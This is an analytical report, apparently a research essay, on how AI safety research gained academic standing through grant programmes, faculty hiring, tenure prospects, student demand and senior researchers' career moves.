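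NSF announced 11 projects that shared $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. That is twice Hendrycks's estimate of an ordinary grant, though several universities had to split theirs. Nine deal with robots, vehicles, power grids or learning systems in general. Only two are mainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois.

Britain's largest programme came from ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research, which put £59 million into a plan to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely. As ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes it, people first write a mathematical model of the part of the world the system will act in, and a precise specification of what it must and must not do there. The AI then has to supply its controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model. A simple program can check the proof,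 so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. The guarantee depends on how well the model represents the world, so ARIA funded 22 theory projects, 16 of them led by universities, on how to write such models and handle their uncertainties. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine more British teams then worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford.

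Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funded 27 projects on testing language models, as announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The recipients also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

Canada's government put $27 million into research through its new safety institute and CIFAR, a national research organisation. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports ten one-year awards of $100,000, each enough for up to two postdoctoral researchers. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports another $700,000 for each of two networks. Together, the awards and networks account for the 2025 total of $2.4 million given in Davidson's (2026) *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in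 Canada*.

The Alignment Project, which the UK institute launched in July 2025, is the only large public programme devoted specifically to alignment. The institute had over £15 million for the project at the start and £27 million by February 2026, when it announced the grant winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Programme | Year | Whose money | Sum | Awards | Winners include |
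|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, alignment of deep learning systems | Call in 2021 | Private | $15.7m | 23 named recipients | David Blei, Dan Klein, Chelsea Finn, David Krueger |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Call in 2023 | Public and private | $10.9m | 11 | Teams at Princeton, Harvard, Pennsylvania, Michigan |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | Public | £59m for the whole programme | 22 theory projects, 9 application teams | Sam Staton, Nobuko Yoshida, Alexandra Silva |
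| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | 2025 | Private | $10m | 27 | Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Arvind Narayanan |
| CIFAR and Canada's institute | 2025 | Public | C$2.4m | 12 | Yoshua Bengio, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, Maura Grossman |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | 2026 | Public, company and private | £27m | 60 | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris, Surya Ganguli |

Most of this money came too late to explain the jump in safety papers at the 2024 conferences. Authors submitted those papers between August 2023 and June 2024, before Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR or the Alignment Project had made any of these awards. NSF's first applicants submitted their proposals only in May 2023, so few could have won a grant, hired a student and finished a paper in time. Open Philanthropy's early grants could have paid for some of the work, but even in 2026, only about a sixth of the safety papers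 checked in the three-conference count had identifiable links to the field's organisations or funders. Grants probably did more to sustain the growth from 2025 on than to start it.

### Peer review and philanthropy

An NSF grant shows a tenure committee more than the amount of money a professor has raised, because other academics review the proposals. The safety programme went through the same merit review as the rest of NSF's work. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, but its employees and those of its partner Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. A professor who won could list an ordinary NSF grant, so the $5 million probably did more for the field's standing than it would have done as direct gifts.

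The Alignment Project also used expert reviewers. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 projects, or about 7.5%. NSF funds roughly a quarter of the proposals it receives, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the Alignment Project began with a short application, which encourages people to apply even when their chances are low. The institute then asked only 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 59% of them. The number of institutions is better evidence of demand than the success rate, since interest had spread far beyond the handful of universities with well-known safety groups.

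Both the government and companies fund the project. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. An academic who regards safety research as company publicity could object to the company money, but most academics would probably see the funding as a British government grant with outside reviewers.

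Philanthropic funders generally rely more on their own staff. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation approved an initial $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. A sceptical academic department can learn little about what specialists think of the work from a quick decision by a foundation's staff, though the speed makes sense for people who expect transformative AI within a few years.

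Universities also earn less from some private grants. Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, which cover buildings and administration, to 10%, while large American research universities often charge the federal government more than 50%. On $1 million of research spending, a university would get up to $100,000 for overheads from Schmidt Sciences and perhaps $500,000 from NSF. The professor can hire the same number of students with either grant, but a dean may prefer the one from NSF.

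Open Philanthropy's link with effective altruism could be a further handicap, since critics had faulted Grace's surveys for such funding. Still, 22 of the 23 researchers Open Philanthropy names from its early programme worked at academic institutions, and many were prominent in subjects other than safety, so the source of the money evidently did not put them off. Their departments may have valued this money less than an NSF grant, but that is a guess based on how universities work, as nobody appears to have asked tenure committees.

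Private money has grown much faster than public money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. These totals cover far more than academic research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of the foundation's 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, puts the next largest philanthropic funder, Longview, at $60 million in 2025, based partly on best guesses.

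Universities may get only a small share of the increase. Coefficient Giving's three largest named examples are all independent organisations: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment group under Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Irving was the UK institute's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. His new group's grant is more than four times the £27 million that the project divided among 60 teams. A young researcher with an offer from such an organisation has less reason to spend six years on the tenure track, so the new funding could make academic standing matter less to the field without raising it much.

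Some philanthropic funding was meant to support academic careers directly. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in 2025 through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered start-up money for new professors' laboratories, including to people still looking for a faculty job. Its favoured topics included AI control and models that pretend to be aligned during training. The main conferences had accepted hardly any papers on these subjects, but researchers who needed several conference papers for tenure could now get funding to work on them. Open Philanthropy also gave Oxford about £4.25 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance.

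### Newcomers and familiar names

Several funders tried to attract people from outside the field. Open Philanthropy told researchers to apply even if they had "barely thought about" its topics. The UK AI Security Institute says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated.

The Alignment Project's winners show that this worked at least in part, since they include researchers who had already built careers in other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists with named chairs, study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They now want to apply the same theory to AI systems, which differ from people in that their designers can make them forget things. Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose path follows a known probability distribution,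 which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

The institute picked these examples to show the range of its portfolio, so newcomers probably received fewer of the 60 projects than the examples suggest. Its other example was Bengio's LawZero. Bengio was also on the project's advisory board, although the institute says that expert reviewers and a separate moderation board did the assessment. In Germany, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports funding for five full-time researchers under Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping. The group will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Its three leaders already worked on the security or safety of language models.

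In Canada, the grants went to researchers who already had good posts. CIFAR (2026) announced four one-year Alignment Project awards of $165,000. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, identifies all four recipients as holders of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, plan to apply statistical methods to alignment. Jiang's project concerns failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Other fields already have tools for such failures.

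Some researchers received money from more than one funder. Open Philanthropy funded Ganguli years before the Alignment Project did, and also funded Daniel Kang of Illinois, who later won a Schmidt Sciences award, according to Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Bengio received money from Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR and, through LawZero, the Alignment Project. This may reflect favouritism within a small circle, or the usual pattern in science, where people who do good work with one grant get another. Nomination schemes favour insiders more clearly. FAR.AI says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom trusted experts nominate for shares of a $12 million fund, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more.

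ARIA went furthest outside the field to find researchers. Among the leaders of its theory projects, only Vanessa Kosoy had a long-standing reputation in alignment. Most of the others were mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, many of whom worked in category theory, the abstract study of structures and the relations between them. Their involvement is little evidence of what machine-learning professors think of AI safety research, because those professors sit on different hiring committees and review for different conferences.

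The awards therefore gave established academics a reason to try safety research, and the field probably gained more from their reputations than they gained from working in it. However, a one-year grant is weak evidence that a researcher has moved into the field permanently.

### When governments dropped the word

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits' names changed too, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris and "AI Impact" in India. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) described the same shift in a report from Canada, which kept "safety"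 in its institute's name.

The renaming did not reduce British funding for alignment. The Alignment Project began five months later, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page still refers to "AI security and safety". The loss was in bias research, which has more to do with AI ethics. A separate British programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 for research on how AI affects whole systems such as health care and energy (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

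A year later, British funding became less certain, for reasons that had little to do with the name. In February 2026 the institute and the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. By August the institute had closed applications and thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

ARIA made a larger cut. It had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to build the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains that AI companies' models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. ARIA then turned the programme towards software with proofs of security, such as a firewall for power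 grids and water systems. It has since moved Safeguarded AI from an area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and now offers new money for cybersecurity. The programme's aim changed along with its label, although ARIA still gives its budget as £59 million.

Schmidt Sciences changed the name of its call from "AI Safety Science" to "Science of Trustworthy AI" in 2026, but the new call still focused on safety and was more ambitious. Its first aim was to understand and forecast misalignment, and another was to oversee systems with superhuman abilities. It offered up to $5 million or more for one project, while the 27 projects of 2025 had received about $370,000 each on average.

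The trend in American public funding is less clear. The renamed institute had never run a large grant programme for universities, so the change of name had little direct effect on their funding. The call for NSF's safety programme is now archived, but the programme was due to cover only 2023 and 2024, so this does not imply a change of policy. The wider cuts were more threatening. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, and the Trump administration proposed to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but professors choosing research topics in 2025 could not have known that it would.

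Government interest in AI safety topics lasted better than its use of the word "safety". In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, which are all commonly listed as safety problems. The grants news site Granted reported in 2026 that NSF and the defence research agency DARPA planned a programme called AI Forge, involving the renamed American AI safety institute. Only universities could apply, and each project would receive about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year. If the programme goes ahead as planned, a single award could be larger than any in NSF's earlier safety programme.

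The federal government's wider policy on AI changed with the presidency. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. These orders dealt mainly with companies and federal agencies, but the reversal suggests that federal support is a poor basis for a six-year tenure case, since a new president can change the government's priorities in less time than it takes to finish a doctorate.

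### Old work under a new name

Once funders pay for "safety" research, academics have an incentive to use that label for work they would have done anyway. If many did so, the sums in the table would overstate how much new safety research the money bought.

ARIA's list is the strongest evidence for this suspicion. Its theory projects include "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets", titles that could belong to research with no connection to AI. Other titles add the programme's name to an existing speciality, as in "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". ARIA could reply that it had asked for this kind of mathematics and wanted the teams to combine it in a single language for describing the world to an AI. That would be a good but incomplete answer, because the agency expanded the mathematical work when it turned to firewalls in 2025,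 which suggests that much of the work was useful for many purposes and only loosely tied to AI safety.

The NSF projects are a milder case. A research group that already built self-driving cars could propose to make them safer without changing direction much, but it could not qualify just by rewording its proposal. NSF refused proposals in which safety was only a by-product of better accuracy, and it required applicants to define the safety property, state the conditions under which it held and show how they would test it. The rules still allowed plenty of research on robots and power grids that Silva and Oduro would have classed as the reliability of narrower systems.

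The Canadian government itself defined AI safety broadly. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave existential risk until later. The two networks that received $1.4 million of the first year's $2.4 million work on bias against dialects and fake evidence in court. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, reports that in March 2026 the programme funded eight more projects from the social sciences and humanities. The applicants did what the funder asked, so they were hardly being deceptive. But with a definition this broad, the total of "AI safety" grants across countries does not measure support for research on loss of control. The Canadian funding also partly answers Silva and Oduro's complaint, because a safety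 programme paid for work on dialect, which they had found almost entirely in ethics papers.

Other grant winners were already doing safety research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new $10M AI Safety Science program* notes that Zico Kolter's research "has long focused on" safety and robustness, and in 2023 he helped show how to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT and other chatbots. Schmidt Sciences' grant may have let him do more of this work, but it did not bring him into the field. Bergemann and Morris, by contrast, would probably not have written about AI alignment without some outside push, although a grant may have been only part of it.

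A proper test would compare what grant winners published before and after their awards with what unsuccessful applicants published over the same years. The Alignment Project would suit this well because it turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, but its grants date only from early 2026, so most of the resulting papers do not exist yet.

Even if researchers were only relabelling existing work as "safety", that would be some evidence of the field's standing. In 2022 Hendrycks still thought "safety" was a toxic word among academics. A professor who added it to a grant application in 2025 must have expected it to help, at least with the funder. An American applying to a federal agency in 2026, however, might do better to describe the same experiments as work on "robustness" or "control".

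## Faculty posts, tenure and students

Hiring and tenure are more demanding tests of a field's standing than grants, because a department that gives someone tenure may employ that person for thirty years, while a professor can drop a topic when the grant for it ends. Evidence from hiring and tenure also takes much longer to appear.

### Advertised posts in computer science

For more than a decade, Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has counted the tenure-track posts that computer science departments advertise, mostly in the United States, and sorted them by research area. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2022) found 437 institutions seeking close to 1,000 people for 2023, and the next edition (Wills, 2024) found 865 posts for 2024. Figures for 2026 come second-hand from *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches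 in Higher Education*, an article on the jobs website Academic Jobs. The article doesn't name the analysis behind them, but the categories match Wills's.

| Hiring year | Institutions | Tenure-track posts | Share in AI, machine learning and data mining | Approximate number of AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | Close to 1,000 | 18% | 180 |
| 2024 | 423 | 865 | 21% | 182 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | 171 |

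AI's share grew by more than half, but the number of AI posts hardly changed. The share rose because departments advertised far fewer posts in everything else. (Academic Jobs also says that nearly half of the 2026 posts were in "AI-related fields", but it gets that figure by adding the 21% in security.)

Wills's summary has no separate category for AI safety, so a safety post would probably count under AI or security. The overall number of AI posts did not grow in these years, so any safety posts that departments created mostly took the place of other AI hires.

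Some advertised posts also go unfilled. The Computing Research Association's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022* followed up 148 institutions and found that 21% had hired nobody, although the figure was only a few per cent among those with doctoral programmes. In 2025, according to the association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill. For unfilled posts of all kinds, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down the offer (46%), compared with 21% for not finding anyone suitable.

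Computing departments are shrinking as well. In the 89 departments the association has followed since 2020, 2025 was the first year in which the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 12.9% fewer students started bachelor's degrees in computer science that year, which makes it harder for departments to argue that they need more teachers.

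### Advertisements that name safety

Some universities have advertised permanent or tenure-track posts in AI safety since 2023. The clearest example is the University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026), which was permanent from the start and roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship. But the post was in York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group, which has spent nearly four decades studying how to show that complex computer-based systems are safe. That tradition is much older than the worry about superhuman AI and owes little to it, so the person York appoints may not work on alignment.

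The German research centre CISPA's job advert, *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI (f/m/d) 2026/2027*, is closer to the safety work that the main conferences now accept. It lists "security, privacy, and safety of AI models and autonomous agents" first among the fields it covers. CISPA offers each recruit three fully funded research staff for the five years before the tenure decision, which makes the recruit much less dependent on outside grants.

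American advertisements tend to mention safety as one of several acceptable specialities. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* has the heading "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", but the examples under it include bot detection and the integrity of online platforms. *Tenure Track Faculty 2025 2026*, from Johns Hopkins University's Whiting School of Engineering, lists the security and safety of autonomous systems as one of seven clusters. CU Boulder wanted someone in "trustworthy and scalable" AI systems and mentioned using methods from programming languages to reason about their safety and fairness. "Trustworthy" is the more common word, and appears in UMBC's *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI* and the University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence*, where work on explainability or fairness would also qualify.

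| Institution | Rank | Date | Place of safety in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of York | Lecturer, permanent | Advertised 30 June 2026 | Title of the post |
| CISPA | Tenure-track faculty | 2026/2027 | Part of the first field listed |
| Binghamton University | Assistant or associate professor, tenure-track | Start September 2026 | One area of interest |
| Whiting School of Engineering | Tenure-track, several posts | Apply by 1 December 2025 | One of seven clusters |
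| University of Arizona | Assistant professor, several posts | Apply by 15 December 2025 | "Trustworthiness", as one option |
| UMBC | Assistant professor, tenure-track | Start August 2027 | "Trustworthy AI" in the title |

These advertisements are examples, not a count, and none of them shows whether the university hired anyone, or whom. They do show that departments no longer avoid the word "safety". Hendrycks thought the word toxic in 2022, and a department would be unlikely to put a toxic word in an advertisement meant to attract applicants. But a department could fill nearly all of these posts with people who work on security, robustness or explainability, which were respectable before 2023. Some advertisements leave safety out altogether, such as the University of Georgia's *Hiring tenure track assistant professor positions*, which is for one specialist in AI security and one in system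 security.

Posts closer to the field's original concerns are often temporary. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* is a one-year job at the centre that Stuart Russell founded in 2016. It may be extended if the work goes well and the funding continues. The University of Oxford sought a research assistant to work with Yarin Gal on "safety alignment" and on jailbreaking, or getting round a model's safeguards, at a salary of £35,681 to £39,424. A department can create jobs like these whenever a professor has the money, without a tenure committee having to decide whether the subject deserves a permanent place.

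New research centres don't always create new posts. In November 2026 New York State announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, involving more than 80 researchers (Keswani, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, 2026). Its interim co-director is Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist who oversees research at Columbia University. The researchers will stay at their home institutions and use a state-backed supercomputer (Newsroom America, *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research*, 2026). The centre therefore gives existing academics a new affiliation and a lot of computing power, but it doesn't add 80 jobs. A senior university administrator's willingness to help lead it, even temporarily, is probably better evidence of the subject's respectability than the number of researchers.

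### Deans, freezes and philosophers

Harvard announced a hiring pause in March 2025. Eighteen months later, its science departments began at least five searches with an AI theme. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, obtained the email in which the dean of science had proposed them. He told department chairs that a joint pitch was "our only opportunity" to get new full-time positions within the next year. He chose AI as the theme because the university's leaders were enthusiastic about it, and he got 5.5 positions approved.

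Harvard wanted people who would apply AI to science, in fields from quantum physics to landscape ecology. Two posts in statistics mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", which is about whether scientists can rely on their results, but none of the searches was for AI safety. A hiring freeze may even hurt safety candidates if departments use their few permitted posts for applications of AI that deans favor. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb thought it prudent to wait a few years before basing long appointments on such a fast-changing technology. His objection also applies to safety research on current models.

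Philosophy departments have also got around their administrators by hiring in AI. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reported in October that more than a dozen of them, including Purdue's and Georgia Tech's, had announced tenure-track searches for AI specialists that autumn. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Charles Lassiter in which over 20% of the discipline's job advertisements mentioned AI. In the data behind Daily Nous' *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, tenure-track posts in AI have outnumbered fixed-term ones in every complete year since 2016.

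This is a real boom, but it is weak evidence of how machine-learning departments regard safety research. Philosophers and computer scientists sit on separate hiring committees, so a computer scientist who thinks safety papers are poor has no say in whom a philosophy department appoints. The subject is also broader than AI safety. Cameron Buckner, who has held a chair in it at the University of Florida since 2024, describes its questions as what it means to have a mind and what counts as knowledge.

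Joshua Thurow, who chairs a philosophy department in San Antonio, told Palmer that many departments struggle to get any hire approved, so they look for something administrators will like, and "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now". If he is right, the advertisements reflect what deans think of AI more than what philosophers think of its dangers. The blog Leiter Reports predicts "a lot of weak appointments", because few philosophers are experts in the subject. Such appointments would hurt the field's reputation in ten years' time.

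One new group works on the large-scale dangers. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the London School of Economics received $5.3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Coefficient Giving, for philosophical research on the largest challenges from transformative AI. The gift shows that the university was willing to house the work, but because it came from a funder that already cares about extinction, it doesn't show that the university would have paid for the work itself.

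### Tenure

No public dataset appears to record tenure decisions by research topic. The closest in computer science comes from *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024). Wills collected the names and ranks of more than 16,000 academics from department web pages at nearly 550 institutions, then compared one year's pages with the next to see who had been promoted, moved or disappeared. But he did not record what they worked on. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments' enrolment, employment and pay, which doesn't help either. Matching Wills's names with those on the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted would give promotion rates for safety researchers and everyone else, though a name that vanishes from a web page could belong to someone who was refused tenure, retired or got a better job.

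Even a complete dataset would show little about tenure yet, because an assistant professor who started in autumn 2023 on a six-year clock faces a decision in about 2029. Any effect of the warnings on new students will take longer still to show up in tenure decisions. Someone who began a doctorate that autumn might finish in 2028 or 2029. Among assistant professors whose previous jobs were reported by departments in *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 17% came straight from a doctorate, while 38% came from a postdoctoral post. With a year or two as a postdoc, such a student would start as an assistant professor around 2030 and come up for tenure around 2036.

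The people to watch now are those whom universities hired shortly before 2023 and had to judge after it. Their departments chose them when the subject had less standing, and their referees write in the light of the warnings. At least four people with records in safety research fit, more or less:

- Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, joined Berkeley's statistics department in 2019.
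- Jaime Fernández Fisac, who works on keeping robots safe around people, joined Princeton in 2020.
- David Krueger joined Cambridge in 2021 and has since moved to Montreal.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021. As a doctoral student he had analysed mathematically, with Russell and others, when a machine would let people switch it off.

Six years from those dates is 2025 for Steinhardt, 2026 for Fisac and 2027 for the other two. These dates are approximate, since many American universities gave faculty an extra year because of the pandemic, MIT's tenure clock is longer than six years, and Krueger moved to a different system before his six years were up. MIT also promotes people to associate professor before giving them tenure, so an associate professor there may not have it yet.

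Two more recent cases are further from a tenure decision. Naomi Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University when she spoke to Transformer. Hers is one of the few known posts to have been filled and not just advertised. Chirag Agarwal, who runs an interpretability and safety laboratory at the University of Virginia, was still an assistant professor in October 2026, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

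These six careers are decent evidence about hiring. Four leading universities hired safety researchers before the warnings, which counts against the idea that working on safety used to make people unemployable. The careers are not evidence about tenure without the outcomes of the reviews and the reasons for them.

The known cases are a biased sample, because people with successful careers are easier to find. Suppose that universities hired 20 safety researchers, of whom ten got tenure, five were refused it and five left before a decision. A search for tenured safety professors would find ten successes and no failures. Universities don't announce refusals, and people who expect one often leave before the vote. In the 2025 figures in *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 38% of the faculty whom departments lost had taken academic posts elsewhere. Some of those moves were promotions and some were probably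 made to avoid being refused tenure, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them. The bias also applies to the years before 2023, so more visible successes now could result from more hiring, with no change in the success rate.

### Safety, or any well-cited work on language models?

If most of these people get tenure, it could be because committees have come to value safety research, or because they reward any well-cited work on language models, whether or not it makes the models safer. The best test would be a candidate whose record rests on topics that matter only to people worried about advanced AI, such as control or scheming. Hardly anyone can have such a record. Silva and Oduro found 16 papers on those two topics at ten conferences in six years. Hendrycks estimates that a student who becomes a professor at a top university has usually led at least eight conference papers, so 16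 papers would be enough for only about two such students.

Real candidates have records that mix safety research with work valued outside the field. Steinhardt and Hendrycks co-wrote MMLU, a test of general knowledge that AI companies used for years to advertise their models' capabilities. Its thousands of citations could satisfy a hiring committee with no interest in safety. Fisac's work on robots would make sense to any control engineer. These mixed records are partly a result of selection, since a researcher who published only what the safety community wanted to read would have struggled to get hired.

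The advertisements also fit the second reading better. If departments had wanted safety researchers specifically, more of them would have said so in the title, as York did. Most list safety beside security, fairness or explainability, and would apparently accept a specialist in any of these just as readily. The number of AI posts stayed flat, so there is no sign that departments added posts for safety.

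Committees probably reward good work on language models and no longer hold a safety motive against the candidate. They may not value the motive, but even this change matters a lot to an assistant professor. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues left extinction out of a paper meant for academics. If candidates can now mention extinction in a tenure file without losing votes, they no longer have to hide their concerns to keep a job. Nobody has shown that they can, and only the referees' letters, which are confidential, would settle it.

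### Students

Student demand has changed faster than faculty posts, and there is better evidence for that change. Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Her account is useful because she had also described academics' earlier suspicion of the field.

Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. The programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Applications grew about 2.7 times a year, close to the rate for safety papers at the main conferences, which increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.8 times a year.

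Applications have risen more than serious interest has, by an unknown amount. One person can apply several times, publicity attracts people with little chance of admission, and chatbots have made all applications easier to write. MATS is also outside the universities, and some of its applicants want to work for an AI company or a nonprofit, not do a doctorate. But MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants, which leaves many people looking for another way into the field, and a doctorate is an obvious one.

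The growth doesn't show why students became interested, because the language models, the warnings and the new money all fell within the same three years, from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to late 2025. Career prospects must explain some of the interest. By Transformer's figures, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and a few papers on interpretability could help a student get a job there.

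Universities have also started to teach the subject. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, taught a course at Harvard called "AI Safety". A course is much easier to create than a post, since it needs only a willing professor and enough students. More of the new degrees are in philosophy. Times Higher Education's *Asia embraces philosophy and AI courses* reports that Fudan University in Shanghai announced a double major in philosophy and AI, and a philosopher who works on a similar programme at Peking University said that demand came mainly from students. A discussion under Daily Nous' *AI & Philosophy Degree Programs* (2026) describes a new major at Arizona State University that covers AI literacy, consciousness and ethics. Like the philosophy posts, these degrees reflect curiosity about AI in general, and students may complete them without reading any research on alignment.

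### How students change what professors work on

A machine-learning professor who can't recruit good students soon has little to publish. A single student who wants to work on AI safety usually gives in to a sceptical adviser, like those Krueger met before 2023. But when many of the best applicants want to work on it, professors who refuse to supervise the topic lose them to colleagues.

If a professor has five doctoral students and replaces one each year, and every second newcomer insists on a safety topic, two or three of the five will be working on safety within five years, even if the professor's views on extinction haven't changed. By then the professor's name is on several safety papers, reviewers start sending the professor more of them, and new applicants assume the group specializes in safety. Grants for safety research make it easier for the professor to agree to safety topics,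 and so do gifts. In Virginia, for example, the security company Mace AI is paying for a doctoral student in Agarwal's laboratory for 2026–27.

Something similar has happened in language processing. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some academics in that field towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the step-by-step computation inside a model. The reasons they gave included "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Both work in the field, so their account is good evidence that these incentives exist, though they did not measure how many professors changed their research in response.

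The pull may have become stronger since. The number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association, so professors are competing for fewer of them, and companies compete for the same people. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they have to be in industry to work on the best models, even though some company employees have little more access to them than academics do.

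Interpretability benefits most from these changes, because a student can do it on a small open model and reviewers like the results. A student who wanted to study how a superhuman system might escape control would need a more committed adviser. When students graduate after five or six years, the professor may keep the topic or switch to whatever the next applicants want to study.

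## Whether senior machine-learning researchers moved into safety

Counting the professors with safety papers would overstate how many chose the field, because those who supervise students on safety topics get such papers without deciding to change subject. How established researchers spent their own time after 2022 is more useful evidence.

Senior researchers could respond to the warnings in four ways: make safety their main research topic, add a safety project to their existing work, take a safety post in a company or government, or speak to the public without changing their research. Making safety their main topic is clearly a move into the field, but taking a post counts as one only if the person stays and had not already worked on safety.

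### Ten prominent cases

| Researcher | Main work before 2023 | Safety-related work before 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Very little | New research direction in 2023, LawZero in 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning | None | Left Google in May 2023 and warns the public |
| David Duvenaud | Probabilistic models | Very little | Alignment research at Anthropic from 2023 |
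| Boaz Barak | Theory of computation | None | Joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on alignment |
| Roger Grosse | How neural networks train | Some | Already at Anthropic when he signed the 2023 statement |
| Nicholas Carlini | Attacks on models | Yes | Same research, at Anthropic since 2025 |
| Yarin Gal | Uncertainty in neural networks | Yes | Research director of the UK taskforce in 2023 |
| Zico Kolter | Optimisation and robustness | Yes | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and led its safety committee |
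| Aleksander Madry | Algorithms and robustness | Yes | Led OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks from October 2023 |
| Anca Dragan | Robots that work with people | Yes | Head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind from 2024 |

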